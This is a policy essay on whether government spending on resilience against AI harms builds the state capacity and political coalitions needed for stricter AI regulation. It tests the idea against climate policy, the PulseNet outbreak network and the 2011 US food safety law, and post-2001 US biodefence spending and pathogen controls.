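# Whether investment in resilience builds the state capacity and political support for stronger AI regulation

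## The argument that defensive agencies make stricter AI rules possible

Governments can restrict which artificial intelligence (AI) systems developers build and release. They can also prepare hospitals, power grids and computer networks for the damage that AI systems might do, whoever builds them. People who study AI policy disagree about whether more preparation makes strict regulation more or less likely. Existing agencies for food safety, biodefence, cybersecurity and AI testing offer some evidence.

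*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes AI harm as a chain of five events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In one example, a criminal uses an AI model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient), gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells the contents to a foreign state. The developer could break the chain near its start by training the model to refuse such requests, while the manufacturer could break it near the end by teaching staff to recognise the emails, letting very few people open the sensitive files, or planting false documents for the thief to find.

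Resilience investment is spending on the later links. It reduces the harm a given AI capability can do without restricting the AI itself. For example, the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H expected AI to become good at finding flaws in software, so they funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattack. Restrictive AI regulation means binding rules on the early links, which limit what developers may train, deploy or release. An example would be a law requiring companies to obtain a government licence before releasing a powerful model. A government centre that tests models but cannot block them is a borderline case. It counts as resilience as long as companies take part voluntarily and the results serve mainly as a warning, but it becomes restrictive regulation once a law makes the tests compulsory or lets the centre stop a release.

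The objection to relying on resilience is that people who feel protected take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Similarly, a developer who expects banks and hospitals to cope with an attack may release a model sooner or with weaker safeguards, and a legislator who has just voted money for vaccines may feel that AI has had enough attention. Advocates of resilience describe a similar effect but count it as a benefit. Bernardi and colleagues write that adaptation could allow more open release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can copy once they are public. Without adaptation, they say, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open release is to restrict it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, recommends resilience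 to governments as a way to compete. It gives the illustration of a country that reaches advanced AI second but eventually overtakes the first because its costs from AI accidents are 5 per cent lower. Neither work measures how developers respond to better defences, so the objection remains a plausible guess.

The reply is that a government that starts with defence finds restriction easier later, because the spending builds state capacity and gives some people a stake in going further. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through skilled staff, information, money and legal powers. A licensing law requires inspectors who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and legislators with some reason to pass it. A country that has built disease surveillance, incident-response teams and testing laboratories has people who know the subject, records of what went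 wrong, and officials who want to prevent a repeat. The first question is whether this leads to any extra regulation. If it does, that regulation would still have to arrive in time and outweigh the extra risk-taking, which is a separate calculation.

### Four routes from defence to regulation

Political scientists call the effect of an existing policy on later politics policy feedback. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed the research and sorted these effects by whether they act on interest groups, officials or the general public. Policies give these groups resources and incentives, and also shape what they learn about which measures work. Applied to AI, the idea suggests four ways defence could lead to regulation: through expert staff, monitoring data, officials who argue for stronger powers, and outside groups that would gain from those powers.

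The most obvious way defensive agencies could make stricter AI rules possible is by building expertise. For that expertise to help, an agency has to hire people who understand advanced models or the harms they can cause, and those people have to learn things on the job that a regulator would need. They have to stay, or train successors, until a legislature takes up a bill. The drafters then have to consult them, and the law has to assign enforcement to their agency or to one that can recruit them. AI companies can hire them away at any point, and a government can let their contracts lapse.

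The most likely failure, though, may be that defensive agencies learn the wrong things. Pierson recounts research by Margaret Weir and Theda Skocpol on the Great Depression. Sweden already ran public works programmes, so its officials were well placed to carry out Keynesian policies, in which the government spends money to create jobs. Britain had built its offices around unemployment insurance, so it could pay out more in benefits much more easily than it could create work. Both states had capacity, and the kind they had shaped what they did next. A team that has spent five years restoring hospital computers after attacks may be excellent at that work and still not know how to judge a developer's claim that its model is safe.

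Pierson is cautious about this kind of feedback. He writes that scholars have found persuasive single cases, but that of all the effects he reviews, those of existing policies on the actions of officials seem "the least well established". He expects them mainly where new government action requires intrusive and complex work, because that work needs specialised skills that a generally competent civil service may lack. Licensing advanced AI fits that description well. He also cites G. John Ikenberry's study of US energy policy, which suggests that a shortage of such skills limits what government can do. Federal expertise was scarce and scattered when the oil crisis of the 1970s came, and policymakers had little on which to build new powers.

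Monitoring data can help persuade legislators that harm is happening and give inspectors something to check. To persuade legislators, an agency must detect incidents, trace them to AI, and publish or pass on its findings. Legislators must then conclude that developers should change their behaviour. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's role in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than smoking's role in disease. For example, sewage testing might detect an unfamiliar virus without showing whether its maker had used an AI model. Even legislators who accept that AI was involved can decide that the victims need better defences, rather than that developers should change. Pierson argues that people rarely agree on the lessons of past events; decades later, Americans still drew opposite conclusions from the Vietnam War and the War on Poverty. Effective defences also leave fewer disasters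 to record, so an agency must count near misses and blocked attacks as well to keep its evidence from weakening.

Regulators need different data to check whether developers comply with a rule. An inspector can't use figures on hospital outages to establish whether a developer has kept its safeguards in place, because those figures describe the victims. Bernardi and colleagues list more useful information: reports of the computing power that companies use for training, results of tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and companies' own figures on how customers use a model. A government that collected only incident reports could use them to argue for a rule but would have few means of enforcing it.

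Somebody inside government also has to make the case. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) explains when officials can do so effectively. It studies US federal agencies between 1862 and 1928, including the Post Office Department and the Department of Agriculture, which came to initiate their own policies. Carpenter defines an agency as autonomous when it can keep acting as it wishes without being checked or reversed by elected politicians, organised interests or courts. Legal powers alone do not secure this autonomy. Middle-ranking officials earn it by building a reputation for doing something useful that no other body does, and spreading it through networks of supporters too varied for any one party to dismiss. Politicians then risk political damage if they reject the agency's proposals.

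An agency that defends against AI harm would therefore have to do a visible job well before its opinions carried weight. Its leaders would have to conclude that defence is not enough, say so, and have enough outside allies that ministers listen. A good reputation can also make officials cautious. Companies disclose their security failures more readily to an agency that cannot punish them, and officials who have built their standing on that trust may not want enforcement powers. Officials who champion stricter rules also need votes in the legislature. Pierson cites a comparison of five US states by Edwin Amenta and colleagues, which found that an established network of policy experts helps to explain why Wisconsin adopted unemployment insurance early, but that expert support was of limited use where it lacked strong backing in the state legislature.

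Some of that backing could come from a constituency, meaning people and organisations with a lasting interest in a policy who will defend or extend it. Spending has to create or enlarge such a group, and the group has to organise, which is hard when each member gains little. Pierson gives many examples of both. After Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand better ones. The American Association of Retired Persons grew partly by selling health insurance that filled gaps in public provision, which gave individuals a private reason to join. He expects such effects to matter most where few organised groups exist yet and a small early advantage can last.

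Makers of defensive technology might benefit from that. However, AI developers already have lobbyists, and Pierson also describes how regulation can unite its opponents. The US regulatory laws of the early 1970s covered companies in many industries at once, and business executives responded by forming or reviving joint lobbying bodies such as the Business Roundtable. The analogy has a further gap, because the veterans received pensions and asked for more of them, whereas defence would lead to restriction only if a group that received one kind of policy went on to demand another.

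### The climate parallel

Climate policy offers the closest precedent for that shift. *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, a 2015 paper in *Science* by Jonas Meckling and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that green industrial policy builds support for carbon regulation. A carbon price puts heavy costs on a few well-organised energy and manufacturing firms and spreads its benefits thinly over everyone else, so the losers fight harder than the winners. Subsidies and mandates for renewable energy change that balance by creating firms and investors that profit from further cuts in emissions. Meckling and his colleagues summarise this as "Carrots buy sticks". According to CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?*, they accept that starting with subsidies and mandates may look less economically efficient, but they think the political support this builds makes the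 later carbon price possible.

Grist's *Want a global carbon price help out local renewable companies first* reported that nearly two-thirds of the 54 jurisdictions that had adopted carbon pricing before 2013 had first introduced either a renewable portfolio standard or a feed-in tariff. A renewable portfolio standard requires a set share of electricity to come from renewable sources, and a feed-in tariff lets households and companies sell the renewable power they produce to the grid. California supported renewables before it set up its carbon market. The US Congress tried to pass a national carbon market without much federal renewable policy in place, and failed.

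The figure shows little more than the order of events, because it covers only places that ended up with a carbon price. Testing whether support for renewables makes a carbon price more likely would also require data on places that subsidised solar panels but never priced carbon. More than a third of the adopters introduced a carbon price without either policy. Countries keen on climate action may also have adopted both renewables support and carbon pricing, starting with the easier one. Grist itself cautioned that industrial policy does not necessarily lead to carbon pricing and that the sequence may not suit every political system.

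Incentives cannot replace penalties either. CleanTechnica's *A balance of incentives penalties works best for clean energy adoption* (2026) covered research that compared several policy sequences. Incentives did the most to speed up clean energy in the near term, but the researchers still saw a need for penalties. The mixed policies they examined introduced penalties 10 or 20 years after incentives, which is a long time by the standards of AI.

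If support for renewables did help to bring about carbon prices, the reason could be that carbon prices hurt renewable companies' competitors. A solar company competes with coal plants, so it benefits from a charge on coal. A cybersecurity company has no such rival among AI developers. It sells more when attackers have better tools, and it wants advanced models for its own products, so a rule that kept those models off the market could leave it with fewer customers and without models it wants to use.

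In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that automated tools for finding software flaws have long outperformed human experts and that anyone could download them. Defenders used the same tools to better effect because they had deeper access to the systems they protected. Defenders with that experience have reason to favour open access. Some funding for defence also comes from AI companies, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage developers to supply more defensive AI.

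Other defenders are more like solar firms. A company that audits models would gain directly from a law that made audits compulsory. Hospitals, schools and electricity suppliers bear the losses from attacks and don't sell defences against them. They might welcome a rule that moved some of the burden to developers, though it would have to compete with their other lobbying priorities. Much therefore depends on whether a programme pays auditors and hospitals or buys software from AI companies, because the two build different lobbies.

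### Alternative or complement

Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer that resilience not lead to stricter AI rules. They present it as an alternative to restricting developers, in response to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that the particular dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" government action. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government through executive orders or emergency declarations. Countries could at least partly enforce nuclear non-proliferation, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck.

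Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones is a few months at most. Holding back the most capable models would therefore delay public access to similar capabilities only briefly. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and keep tightening the rules as capabilities spread. Resilience helps wherever the threat comes from. Somebody planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master laboratory technique. A government can obstruct those steps without regulating AI developers, for example by having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA.

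Kapoor and Narayanan therefore warn that unless policymakers invest heavily in resilience now, they will be forced into measures that are "more onerous and less effective". Like the people who fear risk compensation, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that better defences will mean fewer restrictions, but they welcome that outcome. The capacity-building argument contradicts this shared prediction.

The argument is harder to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's account of why governments neglect resilience. Resilience takes legislation, funding, coordination between agencies and early-warning systems, and they think decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have left the US federal government bad at all of these. Restrictions on AI companies tempt presidents because a president can impose them alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive emergency powers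 over industry. If so, restriction needs less state capacity than resilience does, and a weak state will try it first. That seems true of announcing a restriction but doubtful for administering one, since the licensing regimes Kapoor and Narayanan fear would need a permanent staff able to judge each new model.

Their criteria are also more compatible with the argument than they acknowledge. Institutions built for resilience could make a restriction less extraordinary in two ways. They could record incidents for years before a rule is made, so that it rests less on anticipated harm, and they could advise Congress, which could then pass the rule without bypassing the normal legislative process. The remaining complaint would be that the rule burdens the maker of a tool for what other people do with it.

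Bernardi and colleagues start from similar facts and reach a milder conclusion. They too expect restrictions on capabilities to become less effective over time. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights they hold, and thieves can steal weights that a company meant to keep. But Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to work alongside restrictions, and one of their recommendations, staged release, combines the two. Under staged release, a developer widens access to a model gradually so that society has time to prepare. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by one of the same researchers, compares this "dual-approach" to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also build flood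 defences. The comparison supports doing both, but it does not show that adaptation leads to stronger restrictions, since flood defences do not cut emissions.

The stronger claim, that building defences helps to produce restrictions, is hard to find in this literature. Skocpol makes it explicitly for government in general, arguing that policies "transform or expand the capacities of the state" (quoted in Pierson) and so change what officials can attempt later. Meckling and colleagues explicitly make the coalition version of the claim for climate policy. Among writers on AI, Bernardi and colleagues come closest. They ask governments to fund the measurement of AI risks, set up incident reporting and build frameworks for overseeing leading AI companies. A reader can infer that each of these would help the others, but Bernardi and colleagues do not argue that measurement and incident reporting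 lead to binding limits. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of how well a country could withstand AI risks, including state capacity. They hope governments and developers will use the results to manage those risks, but the reader again has to infer that this would lead to better regulation.

Kapoor and Narayanan imply a version of this argument, though they might not welcome it, when they write that competent policymaking matters for "all future interventions on technological harm". Jackson does not present resilience as a step towards regulation. The argument therefore combines ideas from other fields, and applying it to AI has to be supported by cases.

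### Capture, complacency and political control

An agency can also build capacity that never leads to stricter rules. It may come to serve the companies it deals with, people may assume the problem is under control because the agency exists, or elected leaders may direct it to other work. These failures look alike from outside, but they leave different evidence.

Capture happens when an agency comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, funds or depends on instead of the public interest. The idea owes most to George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler proposed that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He predicted that any industry with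 enough political power would use the state to keep out new competitors. For example, trucks that served two or more railway stations competed with the trains, and in the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited them to 7,000 pounds while letting trucks that served only one station carry 14,000. Similarly, an AI licensing law could grow out of good defensive work, and large developers who would like fewer rivals could still shape its details.

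Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. To establish capture, they require an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the aims written into a statute can stand in for the public interest. A rule that happens to suit a company is not enough to establish capture. Neither is a disaster under an agency's oversight, although *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, describes how people routinely infer capture from one. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the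 public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new arrangement.

Defensive agencies often regulate nobody, so the pressure on them tends to come from their dependence on companies. Pierson notes that ambitious policies can come to rely on information, skilled staff and other resources that only the affected groups have, which gives those groups influence. A testing centre that sees new models only with a company's permission depends on that company from its first day. Evidence of capture would be tests the centre dropped or findings it softened after a company objected, along with letters, meetings or threats to withdraw access that establish the company's intent.

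Complacency, meaning unwarranted confidence that existing preparations are enough, can set in without any lobbying, but it can also suit an industry. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, stress that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and proves nothing about how the commission behaved. The letter does describe how a weak agency could satisfy public demand for a strong one.

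An AI defence agency would have the same effect if legislators cited it as their reason for rejecting a bill, if its budget fell after a few quiet years, or if its staff gave warnings that nobody answered. A drop in public concern is weaker evidence of this effect, because people also lose interest in problems that really have shrunk.

Political control means that elected leaders direct an agency, and they can override its expert judgement even when industry has not captured it. This is often legitimate, since voters may have chosen leaders who want less regulation. The evidence is mostly public and dated, such as executive orders, dismissals, new mission statements and budget requests, and it often appears soon after a change of government. In Carpenter's terms, the agency lacked autonomy because the political consequences of interfering with it were too small to deter politicians. Political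 control is hard to distinguish from capture when companies lobby a president who then instructs the agency. To call that capture, an investigator would need evidence that the lobbying led to the instruction.

### Testing the argument against cases

An agency's capacity can have helped cause a law only if it existed before the law did, and the same statute may give an agency its money, staff and new powers. Capacity that did exist beforehand must also have contributed to the law. Evidence of this would include clauses drafted by agency staff, agency data in a legislature's reports, testimony by officials, and campaigning by groups that earlier spending had paid for. Carpenter and Moss compare loose accusations of regulatory capture to convicting a son of murder because the neighbours heard him quarrel with his father. The mere presence of an agency when a law passed is about as weak as evidence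 that the agency helped bring it about.

A stricter rule may also have other causes. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm or near miss, might have produced the rule anyway, with the agency supplying only the details. Large companies may have wanted it for the reasons Stigler gave. A new party may have taken office, or one country may have copied another. The same politicians may have wanted both defence and restriction all along and passed the easier one first. That last possibility also casts doubt on the carbon-pricing figures.

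Comparison helps with most of these, either with a similar country that faced the same shock without such an agency, or with the same agency in years when no rule followed. Where neither comparison is available, if the capacity existed before the law and the law's text reflects it, that is good evidence that the capacity shaped the rule, but much weaker evidence that the rule would not exist without it.

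## Outbreak surveillance and the 2011 US food safety law

In 1996 the United States began building PulseNet, a laboratory network to detect outbreaks of food poisoning. In 2011 the country adopted its largest reform of food safety law in about 70 years. PulseNet counts as resilience investment because it doesn't restrict food companies, whereas the law contains many binding rules. This sequence fits the argument that resilience investment leads to regulation, but it is harder to establish whether PulseNet helped to produce the law.

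### How PulseNet finds an outbreak

In 1993 hamburgers from a fast-food chain in the western United States infected customers with *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can destroy the kidneys. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, compared the DNA of bacteria from patients with the DNA of bacteria from the meat. As Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues recount in *PulseNet* (2001), state health departments then sent the CDC so many samples that its laboratory fell behind, and results often came too late to do more than confirm what investigators already knew. The CDC decided to teach the states to run the test. The resulting network, PulseNet, started with ten laboratories and one pathogen, and by 2001 it covered all 50 states.

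When a patient's test finds one of these bacteria, the clinical laboratory forwards a sample to a public health laboratory. Technicians there used to cut the bacterial DNA with an enzyme and separate the pieces by size in an electric field, which left a pattern of bands like a barcode. They uploaded the pattern to a CDC database, and the software alerted them if another laboratory had recently submitted the same one. By 2019 every state had replaced this method with whole genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of the bacterium's DNA. A match shows only that the bacteria share an ancestor, so investigators still have to ask patients what they ate and find the same strain in the food.

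The system depends on every laboratory doing the test in the same way. When one laboratory changed its procedure for *Salmonella*, its neighbours couldn't compare their patterns with the ones it produced, which delayed an investigation by several days. Gaps in membership cause longer delays. After a 1997 outbreak from ground beef in Colorado, most member laboratories replied within 48 hours that they had no matching cases, but officials took more than two months to find a related case in Kentucky, which had not yet joined.

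### What the network achieved without new rules

States joined PulseNet at different times and uploaded different amounts of data. Scharff, Besser and colleagues (2016), in *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet*, used that variation as a natural experiment, comparing reported illness with participation between 1994 and 2009. After adjusting for undiagnosed and unreported cases, they estimated that each year the network prevents 266,522 illnesses from *Salmonella*, 9,489 from *E. coli* and 56 from *Listeria*, saving $507 million in medical costs and lost work. The network costs public health agencies $7.3 million. Using a separate model, they estimated that faster recalls directly prevent about 19,800 illnesses and save about $37 million a year.

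Recalls therefore explain only a small part of the benefit. Scharff thinks most of it comes from producers, who take more care because investigators can now trace an outbreak back to them. But the researchers did not observe what producers did. According to Ohio State University's *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet*, they could not separate the effects of cleaner fields and slaughterhouses from those of better-informed officials and consumers. States that joined eagerly may also have been improving their restaurant inspections, which would inflate the estimate. But food crosses state borders, so states outside the network would have shared some of the benefit, which would make the estimate too low. The CDC paid for the research and employed three of the six researchers.

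All the study's data come from before the 2011 law. If Scharff is right, surveillance changed how companies behaved without any new regulation. He would like more agencies to use information "instead of trying to fight the markets". A legislator could read his results as a reason to fund laboratories and leave the law unchanged. The study came out too late to influence the vote, but it shows how good surveillance can weaken the case for regulation as well as strengthen it.

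### From spinach and peanuts to a statute

In 2006 PulseNet helped identify fresh spinach as the source of an *E. coli* outbreak that, by the CDC's count, sickened 225 people in 27 states and killed five. In 2008 it detected an outbreak that would have been much harder to see. On 10 November CDC staff noticed 13 *Salmonella* infections in 12 states with the same unusual pattern. The bacteria were the most common type of *Salmonella* in the country, so a single case in a state would not have alarmed anyone.

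Khan told the Senate in *CDC Response to the Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Typhimurium* that a second cluster then appeared with a very similar pattern. Interviews with patients suggested that the source was peanut butter or chicken, but did not identify a brand. Minnesota officials then found from menus and invoices that King Nut peanut butter was the only food common to two care homes and a primary school where patients had eaten. By 9 January 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food other than meat and poultry, had identified the maker as a Peanut Corporation of America factory in Blakely, Georgia. The CDC eventually counted about 700 illnesses and nine deaths in 46 states, and companies recalled more than 3,000 products.

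The investigation also exposed weaknesses in the law. In the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *Senate Hearing 111-1069* (2009), Senator Johnny Isakson of Georgia said that tests showing *Salmonella* were in the company's filing cabinet when state inspectors visited, but the law gave the inspectors no access to the records. Senator Mike Enzi added that the FDA had not known the plant made peanut butter, because the company had registered it for roasting peanuts and did not have to update the registration. For most foods, the FDA could request a recall but not order one. The Congressional Research Service's *Food Safety* (2010) reviewed major outbreaks and recalls one by one and explained how the bills then before Congress dealt with the problems behind them.

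President Obama signed the Food Safety Modernization Act in January 2011. It lets the FDA order a recall if a company will not recall a product voluntarily. Food factories must identify their hazards, write a plan to control them and show inspectors the records. The act also required the FDA to set safety standards for growing fresh produce, inspect factories at minimum intervals and make importers check their foreign suppliers. It also required extra record-keeping for high-risk foods so that investigators could trace them more quickly.

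### How lawmakers used the data

At the October 2009 Senate hearing, five senators cited the CDC's estimate that contaminated food made 76 million Americans ill each year. That estimate drew partly on FoodNet, a CDC surveillance programme that began at about the same time as PulseNet. FoodNet counts laboratory-confirmed infections in ten states or parts of states, covering about 15 per cent of the population, partly to estimate how much illness food causes. The CDC later lowered its estimate to 48 million, so the figure the senators cited was probably too high.

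PulseNet hardly featured in the political argument. The senators' opening statements do not mention it. The U.S. House committee report on H.R. 2749, the House version of the bill, justified new legislation by citing outbreaks in pistachios, peanuts and spinach and the FDA's weak powers and small budget. But the bill's drafters clearly knew about the network. They required the CDC to expand DNA fingerprinting and the FDA to review illness data every two years and set standards for the worst contaminants. The final act contains similar provisions, so the FDA needs surveillance data to carry out the law as well as to argue for it.

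The officials who ran the surveillance did not campaign for stricter rules. Khan reminded senators that the CDC "is not a food safety regulatory agency" and asked for better disease detection. The official who championed stricter rules was Margaret Hamburg, the FDA commissioner. At the October 2009 hearing, before a different Senate committee, she said that the Senate bill was too weak in places and asked for routine access to company records, the power to seize food from factories that broke the new rules, and a registration fee to help pay for inspections. The FDA had regulated food for a century, and its officials knew which powers it lacked. PulseNet supplied evidence to this existing regulator, but American officials who collect reports of AI incidents have no comparable regulator to pass them to.

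### Other explanations for the law

The Department of Agriculture had already shown that a willing agency could act after a single shocking outbreak, without PulseNet. In 1994, the year after the hamburger outbreak, it declared *E. coli* O157:H7 an adulterant in raw ground beef, which made it illegal to sell ground beef containing the bacterium. The same outbreak also led to the creation of PulseNet, so the surveillance and the first strict rule share a cause. The comparison with the 2011 law is limited, however, because the Department of Agriculture already had inspectors in meat plants and could act under existing law, whereas the FDA needed Congress. The 1993 victims had also eaten at the same restaurant chain, which made the source far easier to find than peanut paste in thousands of products.

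PulseNet also operated for more than a decade before the law passed. In 1998 its laboratories helped investigators link 101 *Listeria* infections, including 15 deaths, to hot dogs and sandwich meat from one plant, and 409 *Salmonella* cases to a toasted oat cereal. Congress did not pass a general food safety reform after either outbreak. Surveillance alone was not enough to bring about reform, so something else must have changed by 2011.

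Party control is one possible explanation for the food safety hearings in Congress. Democrats won the House in November 2006, two months after the spinach outbreak. An oversight subcommittee began investigating food safety when the new Congress met in January 2007, and it had reached its thirteenth hearing by the time of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Outbreak of Salmonella in Eggs* (2010). The outbreak and the change of party came so close together that either could have led to the hearings.

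The bill had support from both parties. Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Senator Judd Gregg, a Republican, started work on the Senate version in 2008. In July 2009 the House voted 280 to 150 for its own version, which fell short of the two-thirds majority needed under a fast-track procedure, according to the *Digest for H.R. 2749* (2009). The next day the House passed the bill 283 to 142, with more yes votes than there were Democrats in the chamber. In *H.R. 2749, the Food Safety Enhancement Act of 2009*, the House Agriculture Committee Republicans complained that the bill put heavy costs on producers without making the FDA spend more on inspections. Democratic control probably explains why the bill got so many hearings and a vote better than it explains the bill's contents.

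Large companies wanted the law too. Supporters of the Senate bill included the Grocery Manufacturers of America, the Food Marketing Institute and the National Restaurant Association, alongside consumer groups. Stigler would have expected big firms to support rules that hurt smaller rivals, and parts of the House bill fit that. It charged $500 a year for each facility but capped the total at $175,000 per company, so a company would have paid nothing for facilities beyond its 350th. The final act fits his theory less well, because Congress dropped the fee and exempted many small farms, against the wishes of large produce growers.

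The losses that companies suffered in outbreaks are a better explanation. Durbin told the October 2009 Senate hearing that contamination at one Georgia plant had cost the peanut industry about $1 billion, because shoppers stopped buying peanut butter from anyone. In 2008 officials had blamed tomatoes for a *Salmonella* outbreak and took about six weeks to discover that the source was jalapeño peppers from Mexico. Tomato growers lost around $150 million. Careful producers therefore had good reason to want stricter rules for careless ones and faster tracing of outbreaks. Producers suffered these losses because officials had detected the outbreaks and warned the public, so surveillance helped create support for regulation among the companies it would cover.

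Consumer campaigners were working on food safety before PulseNet existed. Durbin traced his own interest to a letter from a Chicago mother whose six-year-old son had died after eating a contaminated hamburger. She wrote to him before he left the House at the start of 1997, when PulseNet had barely begun. He would probably have sponsored a food safety bill even without PulseNet.

PulseNet probably contributed most by turning scattered illnesses into a national scandal. Without it, Minnesota might still have traced its own patients' illnesses to King Nut, but investigators would have found it much harder to connect them to hundreds of people in other states who had eaten crackers and other snacks. The network therefore likely helped the law pass when it did, though the 1994 beef decision suggests that a strict law could have passed without it.

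### The law since 2011

Hamburg had warned that the Senate bill's inspection targets would far exceed the FDA's resources. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the agency would need about $3.5 billion over five years to carry out the House version, with fees covering around $1.4 billion. After Congress dropped the registration fee, the FDA had to rely mostly on annual budgets, which fell short of the budget office's cost estimate for the new work.

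The tracing rules have taken even longer. The FDA did not issue its final traceability rule until November 2022. Companies were supposed to comply by January 2026, but in 2025 the agency moved the date to July 2028, more than 17 years after the act. The Food Marketing Institute, which had supported the bill in 2009, was among the trade groups that asked for more time. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the delay suggests weak capture, because it goes against an aim written into the statute and industry sought it. But the rule only works if thousands of companies exchange compatible records, and that difficulty might have forced a delay even without lobbying.

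Surveillance has also shrunk. CIDRAP's *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* reported that in July 2025 the CDC reduced the number of pathogens that FoodNet sites must track from eight to two, *Salmonella* and one group of *E. coli*, and made reporting on the other six, including *Listeria*, optional. The CDC told journalists that funding had not kept up with costs, although *Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network*, a review of the programme's first two decades, put FoodNet's usual cost at under $7 million a year. PulseNet still links 82 laboratories and can detect outbreaks. However, regulators use FoodNet's annual figures to judge whether food is getting safer, so the cut makes it harder to tell how well the 2011 act is working.

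The Consumer Federation of America's *Food & Agriculture* page describes a joint letter in which consumer advocates, public health groups, food companies and trade associations asked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to restore FoodNet. After nearly 30 years the programme had a broad range of supporters, but they wrote the letter only after the cut had taken effect.

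## US biodefence spending and limits on pathogen research and synthetic DNA

With PulseNet, the government paid the staff who tested food and later restricted the people who made it. In biodefence, which means preparation for attacks with germs or toxins, the two groups overlapped. Much of the money Congress approved after the anthrax letters of 2001 went to scientists who work with dangerous pathogens, and most of the later rules applied to the same scientists. There is evidence that the spending trained people who knew the danger well enough to limit it, and also that it enlarged a profession with good reason to object to the rules.

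### Money and laboratories

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million to about $4 billion within a year. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, biodefence spending rose from around $50 million before the attacks to about $1.5 billion by 2003. The money paid for vaccines, drug stockpiles and new laboratories.

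High-containment laboratories work at the upper two of four safety levels, with pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease. Their number began to grow in the 1990s and grew faster after the anthrax attack, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. At the second-highest level, the number of laboratories registered to hold the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

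In 2007, none of the 12 agencies GAO asked was responsible for tracking how many high-containment laboratories the US had, though several needed to know. In 2009, The Scientist reported GAO's finding that no US law would help the government keep track, whereas in Britain a new high-containment laboratory needed approval or a licence from a central body. In a 2014 report covered by Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, GAO still described oversight as "fragmented and self-policing". The number of laboratories had grown according to each agency's mission and the money Congress approved. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), GAO could not establish how often laboratories had failed to inactivate a pathogen completely between 2003 and 2015.

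By then the country had many more people who could work safely with anthrax, but still no office had a count of the laboratories doing this work. Like the Depression-era governments in Pierson's review, the country had built one kind of capacity but lacked another.

The original attack may have come from the defence programme itself. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the case.

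### Rules for holding pathogens

The oldest US controls on pathogens predate the biodefence spending. In 1995 an Ohio man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by post. The next year Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to regulate their transfer. Laboratories that already held select agents did not have to report them.

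Congress closed that gap after the anthrax letters. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess such agents without a peaceful purpose and barred certain people from handling them. In June 2002 the Bioterrorism Act required laboratories to register and staff with access to pass an FBI security check. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the field's main professional body, supported registration.

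These rules bind private laboratories as well as public ones and carry criminal penalties, so they are stricter than anything the government has since applied to experiments. Biodefence spending is very unlikely to have caused them, because Congress wrote them before most of the new money had reached laboratories. The 2002 act also authorised substantial preparedness spending, and fear of another attack produced both the rules and the spending. The small 1996 programme probably helped more than the spending did, because it had already given the CDC a list of agents and some staff to manage it.

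HHS and the Department of Agriculture enforce the rules and also run laboratories that must follow them. The Scientist reported that, after a year-long investigation, GAO criticised the lack of independent oversight in the programme, which oversaw 276 high-containment laboratories.

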